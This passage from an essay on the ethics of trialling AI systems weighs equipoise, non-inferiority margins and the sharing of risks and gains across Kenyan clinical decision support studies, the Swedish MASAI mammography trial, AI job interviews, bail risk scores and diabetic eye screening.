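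### An AI adviser in Nairobi

Two studies in Kenya raise the same issue for an AI that advises. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may then ignore. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that officers used an earlier version, which they had to call up themselves, in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024.

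The first study began as a rollout. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 visits to officers with and without it. Most of the team worked at Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the AI, graded the notes from 5,666 visits. From March onwards, officers with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 6 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits).

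The notes are an awkward surrogate here because the AI prompts officers based on the same notes that the panel graded. An officer who adds a missing detail after a warning will get a better grade even if the patient's treatment stays the same. The largest improvement, 32%, was in recording the patient's history and examination. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of the roughly 40% who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

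The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. The team included researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome programme in Kenya and the University of Birmingham, along with Penda staff who had worked on the first study, but nobody from OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the AI and 51 to work without it. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided whose treatment had failed. Failure could mean a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral, a missed diagnosis or, rarely, death.

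Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Officers with the AI again wrote better notes. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm, and reviewers attributed none to the AI. Senior author Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

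### Why the two figures point different ways

Before adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

They do not explain the reversal, but their count of patients at each clinic suggests a likely cause. Because they randomised officers and not patients, the share of patients from each clinic differed between the two arms. The AI arm had 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control arm had 401 and 585. If treatment without the AI failed for 4% of patients at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and the AI cut both rates by a quarter, the AI would be better at each clinic. But the combined failure rate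 would be 2.8% with the AI and 2.2% without it, because most of the AI's patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often.

For that reason the adjusted figure is the better guide, though a result that changes direction with the adjustment deserves some caution. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

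A result that is not statistically significant can still favour one side. Someone who began with no opinion and trusted the adjusted figure would now be about 94% sure that the AI reduces treatment failures at least slightly. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Mateen estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling them at the pace of the first trial would take more than three years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

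### Whether the first study had ended equipoise

The trial began four days after the first study stopped collecting data, and Korom and colleagues posted that study's results on 22 July 2025, six days after the trial had enrolled its last patient. The wider profession therefore could not have reached a consensus on those results while the trial was enrolling. People at Penda knew more, because they had watched officers respond to the warnings for months and their own audits of the tool were encouraging. Under Freedman's standard, their preference for the tool would not have made the trial unethical.

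If the results had appeared in April, they would have nearly settled whether the AI improves notes, but not whether it improves patients' health. The only evidence on health was a small difference among the minority of patients who answered the telephone. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, told Time that the study was what he had been waiting for, and that "we need much more" of this kind of research. The first study therefore did not end equipoise about patients' health, which is what the trial set out to measure.

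### What doctors in Kano saw

A Nigerian study gives another reason to distrust grades based on notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano between January and May 2025. A health worker saw each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading an AI's comments. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. Only the doctor's plan affected the patient's care, so the researchers could compare the AI with no AI for every patient without needing equipoise. But they could not learn how patients would have fared under the AI's advice.

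The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and thought the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors who had examined the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered this by only about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The AI's comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests to their plans, of which only one would have been positive. The researchers found a higher rate of positives when they tested adults with relevant symptoms.

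Academic doctors also graded the written plans for 59 patients without meeting them. These patients were chosen mainly because the first doctor had judged their plans harmful or very different in quality. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI assistance. The doctors who had treated these patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics may have been right, since they were more highly trained and gave more credit for treating high blood pressure, which harms people slowly. But the gap shows how much an assessment of an AI can depend on whether the assessor has met the patient.

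The AI, staff and patients differed from those in Nairobi, so this study cannot show that AI Consult fails to help. But it weakens the error rates from the first Kenyan study as evidence about health. In the World Bank's version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries, while Mateen is working to introduce AI Consult around the world. Informed people now disagree about what clinics should do, so Evans and London's condition for a new trial seems to be met.

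### Five verdicts on the Kenyan trial

A follower of Freedman would have approved starting the trial, because nobody had shown that the AI improved patients' health. The trial has more trouble meeting his second condition, that it should be able to settle the dispute, because Agweyu and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care have an effect that large, so people who expected a modest benefit can still expect one. The result does make a halving unlikely, which should temper the most enthusiastic claims.

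The trial had a safety board but no rule for stopping early if the AI did well. Agweyu and colleagues give as their reason that the AI only advised clinicians and did not manage patients. This is a weak reason, because patients treated without the AI miss any benefit it offers, even if it only gives advice. The omission probably didn't affect this trial, because there were few treatment failures and the difference between the arms was small.

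Miller and Brody could accept the trial even if every expert had already favoured the AI. The question was valuable, patients gave written consent, and those in the control arm got ordinary care. If the AI does prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients, the 4,654 people in that arm had about 23 more failures than they would have had with it. Many of these would have been return visits for symptoms that had not cleared up. A committee could reasonably judge the net risk small, although a few of the failures could have been serious.

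MacKay's policy equipoise may also apply, because the researchers needed permission from two county governments and a national commission. Neither arm was known to be worse than the best proven policy, so the trial meets that standard. A later trial might not meet it if someone had by then proved that the AI improved health. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding computers and support staff, so a government could hardly claim to be unable to afford it.

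Supporters of deployment without a trial could have pointed to Korom and colleagues' estimate that the AI would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. Acting on that figure would have been a mistake, or at least premature, because it counted errors in notes, whereas Waymo's record counts injuries, which matter in themselves. A trial has since found no sign of harm and a probable small benefit. This strengthens the case for deploying the AI as an inexpensive aid to clinicians, but it doesn't justify treating each month of delay as an emergency.

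People who think patients' permission matters most have more reason to object to the rollout than to the trial. Patients in the trial agreed in writing after learning that clinicians would use a tool incorporating AI. For the rollout, Penda relied on its general consent form, and the ethics committee saw no need for anything more. Korom and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 22% of eligible visits in which the patient had not signed that form, but officers who had the AI presumably used it in those visits too.

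## When others gain and the people exposed bear the risk

Patients in the Nairobi trial risked getting bad AI advice, but they also stood to gain from good advice. In many other cases, most of the gains from an AI go to someone else. A hospital may want to reduce its radiologists' workload, a company may want cheaper recruitment, and a court may want fewer crimes by people awaiting trial.

Equipoise leaves these gains out because it compares the arms of a trial only by what they do for the people assigned to them. Suppose the benefits office's AI is as accurate as its caseworkers and costs half as much. Equipoise permits a trial but gives no guidance on who should get the savings. If instead everyone knows that the AI wrongly refuses slightly more people, equipoise forbids the trial, whether the savings would pay for school meals or managers' bonuses. MacKay's version takes account of money,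 but only to work out what a just government could afford. None of these versions determines how much worse an AI may turn out to be in exchange for a saving, which anyone designing a non-inferiority trial has to decide.

### Four kinds of beneficiary

*The ethics of non-inferiority trials* (Annoni, Sanchini and Nardini, 2013) describes a gap in all clinical research between the people who risk harm and those who may benefit. With AI, those who benefit may be future users, other patients, the public or the deploying firm.

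Future users are the people who will later go through the same process, such as next year's benefit applicants. They will be exposed to the AI's errors, so, like participants, they want it to be accurate. Other patients gain when an AI frees staff to treat them, and they run none of its risks. Outside medicine, the same is true of anyone else who needs the same staff. The public may gain as taxpayers, or as people whom a court's decisions protect from crime. The deploying firm gains from lower costs or higher sales, and it can profit from a mediocre AI if it is cheap.

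A trial measures how participants fare, so it usually shows what future users would gain. It seldom measures whether the time an AI saved benefited anyone. Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) object that non-inferiority trials let patients give up some benefit for lesser advantages that are "claimed though often not proved". The advantages they mean, such as convenience, at least go to the patient, so an unproved advantage for somebody else is an even weaker reason to accept a loss.

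### One radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's account of the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The trial tested whether an AI could make the second reader unnecessary for most women.

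In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, women came for screening as usual, and a computer assigned each woman's images to an arm after staff had taken them. In the control arm, two radiologists read the images. In the AI arm, a commercial system called Transpara first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for riskier images, marks showing where the AI suspected cancer, but they always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back. The radiologists knew which arm's images they were reading, though the women did not know which arm they were in. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which arm's images to read.

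An early analysis covered about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 83,231 readings in the control arm and 46,345 in the AI arm, a cut of 44.3%. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour the saving would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI arm and 203 in the control arm, and false alarms were equally common in both. The additional detections may not all have benefited the women, because 22 of the 41 were "in situ", meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some such cancers would never have caused harm if left untreated.

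The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than the cancers that screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control arm had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by presenting the 12% reduction as established. The trial provides better evidence that the AI helped radiologists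 find cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the control arm, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

### What a 20% margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and its margin allowed the AI arm up to 20% more interval cancers than the control arm. Lång and colleagues say they chose this figure "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". At the control arm's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, a 20% increase is about 350 extra interval cancers per million women.

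In return, the health service would have saved radiologists' time. The AI saved about 0.92 readings per woman, which is 920,000 readings for a million women, or roughly 18,400 hours at 50 readings an hour. Dividing those hours by the 350 extra interval cancers gives a little over 52 hours of a radiologist's time for each one. Anyone who accepts the whole margin accepts that little more than a week of a radiologist's work could be worth one more woman's cancer being missed at screening.

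In practice, the trial was much stricter than this, because the whole confidence interval had to be below a 20% increase and interval cancers are rare. At the control arm's rate, an AI that truly caused 20% more interval cancers would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of passing, and one that caused 10% more would have had about a 1 in 11 chance. Even an AI that matched the usual two readers would have passed only about a quarter of the time. Transpara passed because the AI arm had fewer interval cancers than the control arm. In a large enough trial with the same margin, an AI that caused 15% more interval cancers would almost certainly pass.

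The margin matters mainly to future users, since it determines which systems pass. The women in the trial's AI arm bore whatever risk the AI posed, regardless of the margin. There were 53,043 of them, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. If the AI had caused 20% more interval cancers, about 19 of those women would have had one because of it.

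The women's protection came from earlier evidence and from the stopping rule, which was weak. The investigators could halt the trial if screening in the AI arm found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, but they planned to check this only after 80,000 women had enrolled. By then, a fall that large would have meant about 80 missed cancers. The investigators also monitored the overall share of women called back throughout the trial, which might have given some warning. An extra check at 20,000 women would have been better, because a fall from 5 to 3 would have meant about 30 cancers found in the AI arm and 50 in the other, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time.

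### Who may accept the margin

Some critics think nobody may accept such a margin on patients' behalf. The pharmacologist Silvio Garattini and his colleague Vittorio Bertele' stated their conclusion in the title of their 2007 paper, *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests*. Garattini then drafted an opinion for the National Bioethics Committee, which advises the Italian government, and the committee approved it unanimously. The opinion, *Bioethical Problems in Clinical Experimentation with Noninferiority Plan* (2009), argues that patients' interests must not come second to anyone else's, and that even a cheaper drug would be hard to accept if it might be slightly worse. The committee doubts that many patients would join these trials if the consent form explained them clearly.

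The opinion's most striking example is COMPASS, a trial of two drugs for heart attacks. Doctors expected about 70 deaths per 1,000 patients, and the trial would have counted the new drug as equivalent even if 35 more patients per 1,000 had died. MASAI's margin was a hundredth as large in absolute terms, and it concerned cancers rather than deaths. The Committee would still object to a margin that reflects the health service's workload, and it wants researchers to test whether a new option is better.

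That demand would come close to banning the use of AI tested in MASAI. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need about 1.2 million women, more than ten times as many as MASAI enrolled, to show reliably that an AI reduces them by 12%. Without such a trial, the second reader would have to stay, even if her time could save more lives elsewhere.

Annoni and colleagues reply that critics of non-inferiority trials condemn a method because drug companies misuse it. They compare this to condemning opioid painkillers because some people take them for fun. In their view, a trial is acceptable if the knowledge it produces is worth the risk to participants and the trial avoids serious lasting harm and exploitation. This is a good answer to the claim that all such trials are wrong, but it doesn't settle who should decide how large a loss is tolerable. Annoni and colleagues quote another critic,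 J. H. Powers, who complains that investigators have already judged the possible loss "clinically acceptable" before anyone enrols.

Patients can sometimes judge for themselves whether a risk is worth taking, because they also get the compensating benefit. Nunn, Meredith and colleagues, in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials/Authors' reply*, give the example of tuberculosis, where drugs already cure so many patients that a new regimen could hardly do better, but a shorter course would spare patients months of potentially toxic drugs and save money. Tannock, Buyse and colleagues (2024), in *The tyranny of non-inferiority trials*, complain that the demand for non-inferiority has held back lower doses and shorter treatments. With such treatments, a patient can weigh a slightly smaller chance of a cure against fewer side effects. A woman at a screening clinic gets no such benefit, because the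 time the AI saves goes to somebody else.

A woman can still agree to take the risk for other people's sake, if she knows about it. The Swedish programme mentioned the trial in its invitation letters and text reminders, which linked to a website with the details. The national ethics authority waived written consent. Women could opt out when they arrived and have the usual two readers, so they lost nothing by refusing, unlike someone who refuses an AI at the benefits office. Only 127 of 80,160 women opted out. That suggests few had strong objections, but many people never follow a link in a text message, so it is weak evidence that the rest had accepted the trial's margin, which allowed the AI to pass even if it led to an extra interval cancer for about 1 woman in 2,800. Lång and colleagues do not report whether the website explained this margin, though one sentence would have been enough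 to do so.

The investigators know best what a radiologist could do with 52 hours, but radiologists also benefit from a lighter workload, so they should not decide alone how much risk to screened women those hours justify. A public health authority has a better claim to decide because it answers to both the women being screened and the patients waiting for other scans. Many people belong to both groups at different times. A woman whose mammogram gets one reader this year may need an urgent scan next year, which makes the arrangement fairer than if the risk and the benefit always fell to different people.

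That argument depends on the freed time going to patients. Jessie Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), said that freeing radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but the trial did not set out to measure waiting times. If the hospital employed fewer radiologists, the gain would go to taxpayers instead.

Whoever accepts a margin also has to consider the next version of the AI. The Committee warns that a "non-inferior" drug can become the standard against which researchers test its successor, so that small losses accumulate. If four successive versions of an AI each led to 20% more interval cancers than what it replaced, the last would lead to about twice as many as the original two readers. *The tyranny of non-inferiority trials* proposes dropping the labels "superiority" and "non-inferiority" and calling all these trials "comparative". An authority would then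 have to look at the estimated effect, its uncertainty and the work saved, instead of relying on whether the AI passed. It would still have to decide how many extra cancers, if any, to accept in exchange for the work saved.

The decision to start MASAI should be judged by what was known in April 2021, not by the trial's good result. Nobody had then published a randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Earlier research suggested that two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one does, which was a reason for concern. But studies of old images suggested that an AI could tell mammograms with a high probability of cancer from those with a low one, so the riskiest mammograms could still go to two readers. That was a reasonable basis for a trial, and it would have been just as reasonable if using the AI had led to 19 more interval cancers.

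The result does affect what it would be ethical to do next. In a similar trial now, the women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists without AI might be the ones with cause to complain. It is still uncertain whether the result would hold elsewhere, because a single centre read all the images, most of its radiologists were experienced, and it used one make of mammography machine.

### Seventy thousand job applications

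When a company runs the experiment, there may be no public authority to represent both sides. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible and were randomly assigned. About 60% of these applicants got an AI interviewer, 20% got a human one, and 20% could choose. The firm set these proportions.

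The AI, named Anna, spoke with applicants by telephone and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's score on a standard test, and decided whether to make an offer.

Applicants assigned to the AI received an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a recruiter. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. When applicants could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. But 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems.

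The deploying firm hired more people from the same pool of applicants, but it may not have saved money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. Hiring also became slightly slower, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted themselves.

Applicants assigned to the AI also gained, on average. If the 13,557 people assigned to a recruiter had received offers at the same rate as those assigned to the AI, about 140 more of them would have received one. Whether future applicants will gain depends on the number of jobs. During the experiment, recruiters made offers to anyone who met a standard, and client companies kept asking for more staff, so an offer to one applicant did not necessarily take a job from another. If the number of vacancies were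 fixed, using the AI for everyone could change who got the jobs but would not benefit applicants as a group, while the firm could still have cheaper interviews.

The good result is again weak evidence about whether the experiment was fair to begin with. When Jabarian and Henkel later asked the firm's recruiters to guess the effect on offers, 36% expected the AI to reduce them and 15% expected it to increase them. By Freedman's standard, that is enough disagreement for a trial. But the applicants' chances of a job were at stake, and the applicants knew less than the Swedish women did. The invitation was the same in both arms and mentioned neither an experiment nor an AI. A University of Chicago ethics committee approved the study. After it ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

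The results may not apply to other kinds of hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian suggests that AI interviewers currently suit structured roles with many applicants.

An AI interview can also shift work onto applicants. A human interview takes the recruiter's time as well as the applicant's, so firms have a reason to limit how many they hold. In one experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four positions and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. The 1,108 who completed it spent roughly 650 hours in total, which is more of its recruiters' time than any firm would have spent on four positions.

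### Defendants and the public

In pretrial release, defendants bear the risk of needless detention, while the public gains if fewer people commit crimes before trial. Few defendants would agree to this exchange, and they can't opt out. If the court in Dane County had followed the risk score alone, roughly 11 more people in every 100 would have faced cash bail than under the judge's decisions. This would not clearly have reduced mistaken releases, so some defendants might have borne the extra burden without any benefit to the public.

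The exchange is harder to judge if the benefit is real. Suppose that, for every 1,000 defendants, a newer AI set bail for 110 more people than a judge would and prevented 20 offences. If each of the 110 spent ten days in jail before raising the money, they would together spend 55 days in jail for each offence prevented. Some of them would not have committed an offence if released.

A lenient AI would instead help defendants and might put other people at risk. Using the same score alone would do this in Utah, where it recommended release far more often than judges granted it. The possible victims, like pedestrians near a driverless car, would have no say. Judges often overrule AI advice, according to studies that Jabarian and Henkel cite, so an AI that only advises them shifts less risk in either direction.

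### Four answers

There are at least four ways to decide when other people's gains can justify a risk. The table applies them to the Swedish trial, the job interviews and a trial in which the Dane County score alone determines bail.

| Rule | Mammography | Job interviews | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only participants' own benefit | Allowed, but workload could not justify the margin | Allowed | Not allowed |
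| Cap the net risk | Allowed | Probably allowed | Not allowed |
| Require shared benefits | Allowed if patients get the freed time | Allowed if applicants can fall back on a human interview | Not allowed |
| Weigh everyone's interests together | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed on present evidence |

A rule that counts only participants' own benefit is closest to equipoise and to the Italian committee's view. It allows the Swedish trial because the AI might well have helped the women themselves, and it allows the job experiment because recruiters disagreed about how applicants would fare. But it would also forbid some very good trades, such as using an AI that caused one extra interval cancer per million women and freed 18,400 hours for other patients. It also ignores harm to people outside the trial. If a court tested an AI that released every defendant, the rule would approve the trial because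 each defendant would benefit, however many people they went on to hurt.

A cap lets other people's gains count, but only when the risk to each participant is low, as in the net-risk test. In the Swedish trial, an AI at the limit of the margin would have led to one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women, and any woman could avoid that risk by opting out. Most committees could reasonably accept that. If the AI in the job interviews had reduced offers by as much as it in fact increased them, about 1 applicant in 100 would have lost an offer of a job paying $280 to $435 a month. That is a real loss, but many applicants were applying to several recruiters at once, and a committee could probably accept it if the firm told applicants about the experiment. Setting bail for 11 more people in every 100 would exceed any sensible cap. The weakness of a cap is that it does not govern what happens to the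 gains, so a company could impose a small loss on each of several million people and keep all the savings.

Requiring that the benefits be shared addresses this. In the early analysis, the AI saved about 740 hours of reading, enough to give each of the 861 women called back in the AI arm another 50 minutes of a radiologist's time. The recruitment firm could offer a human interview to the roughly 12% of applicants who refused the AI or had technical problems. That would cost about 30 cents for each AI interview. The firm saves $1.18 per interview at the lowest vendor price but only 42 cents at the middle price, where the offer would use up most of the saving.

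Sharing the gains does not work for bail, because a county cannot give someone in jail a fair share of public safety. It could pay people for the days of liberty they lose, but they would not have agreed to that exchange. Sharing is therefore better as an extra condition on a risk that is already acceptable than as a way to make a risk acceptable.

The remaining answer is to add up all the gains and losses, whoever they fall on. This would permit the Swedish trial even if experts expected a few more interval cancers, as long as 52 hours of a radiologist's time prevented more harm elsewhere. The Dane County score would fail only because there is no clear gain in safety to offset the extra bail. The hypothetical newer AI could pass if the 20 offences were serious assaults, but probably not if they were shoplifting. The main objection is that a court could jail any number of harmless people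 if doing so prevented enough crime. Annoni and colleagues call their analysis consequentialist, but they avoid this result by setting limits on harm and exploitation before weighing gains and losses.

A cap combined with sharing seems the most defensible of these rules. Gains to future users, other patients and the public can count in favour of a trial once the risk to each person is low. A firm's profit should count for very little, because the firm can pay for its own safeguards. The people exposed to the AI's errors should also have first claim on any savings. In the benefits office, the savings should first pay for the panel that re-examines refusals.

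## Who judges the uncertainty, and what exactly is compared

Any cap on risk depends on someone's estimate of how much harm the AI might do. Equipoise raises the same problem, because a committee must first decide whose uncertainty counts and what to compare the AI with. For a new drug, the uncertainty that counts is usually that of the doctors who treat the disease, and the drug is compared with the treatment they give now. For an AI, the people who know most may work for the company that sells it, and the alternative may be a decision by a skilled professional or a wait for one.

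### How much disagreement is enough

Freedman allowed a trial while experts disagree, but he didn't say how many of them must be on each side. Fred Gifford criticised Freedman's reliance on the expert community in *Community-Equipoise and the Ethics of Randomized Clinical Trials* (1995), and has since asked whether equipoise ends only when all the experts agree or as soon as most of them do. A single dissenter can keep a trial going if agreement must be unanimous. If a bare majority is enough, a panel of 21 people who each prefer one of two treatments can never be in equipoise, because one treatment will always have a majority.

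Gifford also thinks that disagreement among experts can end too early. If all experts started out undecided and weighed evidence the same way, a few good results would end clinical equipoise long before it would be sensible to change national practice.

London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, reply that real experts often weigh evidence differently, and that sceptics may want more evidence than enthusiasts. They imagine asking every informed expert how confident she is, from 0 to 100%, that the new option is better, and plotting the answers. Equipoise requires at least a reasonable minority of experts on each side of 50%.

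The distribution of expert opinion matters too. If everyone is close to 50% because nobody knows much, cheaper studies should probably come before a trial. If experts are firmly split into two camps, even a good trial may change few minds. In 1970 a well-run trial found that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors were unpersuaded. London and colleagues think the best time for a trial is earlier, when most experts still lean towards the old option and a few well-informed ones strongly favour the new one.

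They leave open how large the minority must be, and whether a few very confident experts outweigh many who lean slightly the other way. Two committees could therefore look at the same plot and disagree, as they could under the net-risk test. People often know little about an AI system at first, as with embryo selection in 2021, and at that stage a better test on old cases is more useful than a trial.

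Another philosopher, Scott Gelfand, asked whether experts must actually disagree or whether it is enough that well-informed people could reasonably disagree. Suppose all the caseworkers in the benefits office reject the AI because they dislike the company, or all welcome it after a slick demonstration. If actual disagreement is required, their unanimity rules out a trial in both cases. If reasonable disagreement is enough, a committee may approve the trial, but it has to assess the evidence itself, with the experts as advisers.

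Gelfand concluded that Freedman's condition, on its best reading, forbids too many trials, the same objection Freedman had raised against requiring exact balance. For a new AI, reasonable disagreement seems the better test, because few people outside the company will have seen enough evidence to form an informed opinion.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

The developer usually knows most about where its AI fails, but it also gains most from a favourable verdict. It can make doubt look unreasonable by publishing only its good results. It can also prolong a disagreement by withholding bad results that would settle it. A committee should therefore see all the test results before it asks anyone whether the matter is uncertain.

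The professionals who know the work best may be the ones the AI would replace. Caseworkers know how a half-finished form can mislead a reader, but their jobs may depend on what they say about the AI. Letting them decide would therefore give an interested party a veto, though excluding them would waste their knowledge. The office could instead ask them for predictions it can check. If a caseworker expects the AI to mishandle irregular work histories, the office can check how the AI did on old files of that kind, whatever the caseworker's motives.

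The bioethicist Robert Veatch argues that only the participant's evaluation of the options matters morally, not the experts'. In his view, even she need not be undecided, provided her consent is informed and free and she is not exploited. This standard suits a volunteer who can withdraw better than a benefits applicant, who can't easily refuse or tell from her own experience how often the AI makes mistakes.

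Applicants know how mistakes affect them. A statistician has no special insight into whether eight weeks of waiting is worse than a slightly higher risk of a wrongful refusal. The people affected should therefore help decide which outcomes the trial measures and how much each one matters, both at the start and when a committee reviews interim results. Estimates of the AI's accuracy should come from people who have studied the evidence.

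### Fourteen panellists

Nichol and colleagues asked a panel about equipoise for AI in a Delphi study, a method in which organisers question experts over several rounds and base each round on the previous answers. They invited 24 people and 14 accepted, including three eye specialists, three bioethicists, two patient advocates and one person from the AI industry. In the first round, 12 panellists answered open questions about a trial of an AI that screens young people for diabetic eye disease. Ten then rated statements based on those answers from 1 to 5, and 13 contributed to a final online meeting.

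The question about equipoise began with the statement that it can be hard to establish for medical AI. Most panellists thought equipoise for medical AI was not that different from equipoise for other treatments. They agreed less on what the uncertainty should be about. Several thought it should concern what happens after screening, such as whether patients get further tests and care, while two thought screening alone could be enough. One worried that the broader standard could become a reason not to screen uninsured people.

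At least 80% of raters agreed with each of nine statements. One was that nobody can evaluate the AI's clinical value without first comparing it with the care an ophthalmologist would provide. Another was that its social value depends on gains and losses in different groups, counting the people who get treatment as well as those who get a diagnosis. The panel also wanted clearer ways for patients to contribute.

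The panel split on four statements, three of them about whether evaluating AI differs from evaluating other treatments. For instance, panellists agreed that knowing whether an AI will work at other sites is a key problem, but disagreed on whether this distinguishes AI from other treatments.

Only ten people rated the statements, so eight were enough for strong agreement. All the panellists were based in the United States, and they considered only one use of AI. In the scenario, earlier work had already shown the AI to be safe, effective and equitable in young people, which left less to be uncertain about. Michael Abramoff, a co-author of the study, is a director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the AI in the scenario, and another co-author, Risa Wolf, led the trial it describes. The study is better evidence of which questions divide specialists than of what the wider profession believes.

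### From a screening result to treatment

In her reply to the study, Sullivan proposes that the uncertainty should be about how everything that happens to patients when a clinic uses the AI compares with everything that happens to them now. The comparison includes how many people each arrangement reaches, how long they wait and whether they complete a referral. It also includes tasks the AI was not built for. An eye doctor looking for diabetic damage may notice a swollen optic nerve, which an AI that detects only diabetic damage would miss.

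The trial in the scenario, known as ACCESS, went some way towards this. The investigators had found that young people from minorities and poorer households were less likely to get the recommended screening for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness, and more likely to have the disease. At two clinics, they compared an AI exam during diabetes care with screening by an eye-care professional. They measured how many young people completed an exam, and whether those with a positive AI result were more likely to then see a professional. The trial, published in 2024, found that the AI increased both screening and follow-up.

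An invented example, with numbers chosen to disfavor the AI, shows why the measure matters. Suppose 100 young people have the disease. An eye doctor would detect it in 96% of those she examined, but only 50 keep the appointment, so she finds 48 cases. An AI at the diabetes clinic detects 80% of cases but examines everyone, so it finds 80 despite being less accurate. However, those 80 people still have to see an eye doctor, while the other 48 are already in her office. If fewer than 60% of the 80 go, the AI will get fewer people to a doctor who can treat them than the original appointments would.

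One panellist wondered whether researchers measuring follow-up may only observe how many children with positive results see an ophthalmologist, or whether they must make appointments for those who don't. Making the appointments would be kinder, but the trial would then show how the AI performs with a research team arranging follow-up, which most clinics don't have. A sensible compromise is to record who goes without help within a few weeks and then help the rest, as long as the delay is medically safe.

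### The best expert, the average one or the queue

Even a comparison of whole pathways must specify which human makes the decisions in the old one. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, consider the best clinician, the worst, the average and whoever is reasonably available. They settle on the best clinician who is reasonably available, who will often be the person the AI replaces. The department's best clinician can't see every patient, and a poor clinician who happens to be free seems too low a standard.

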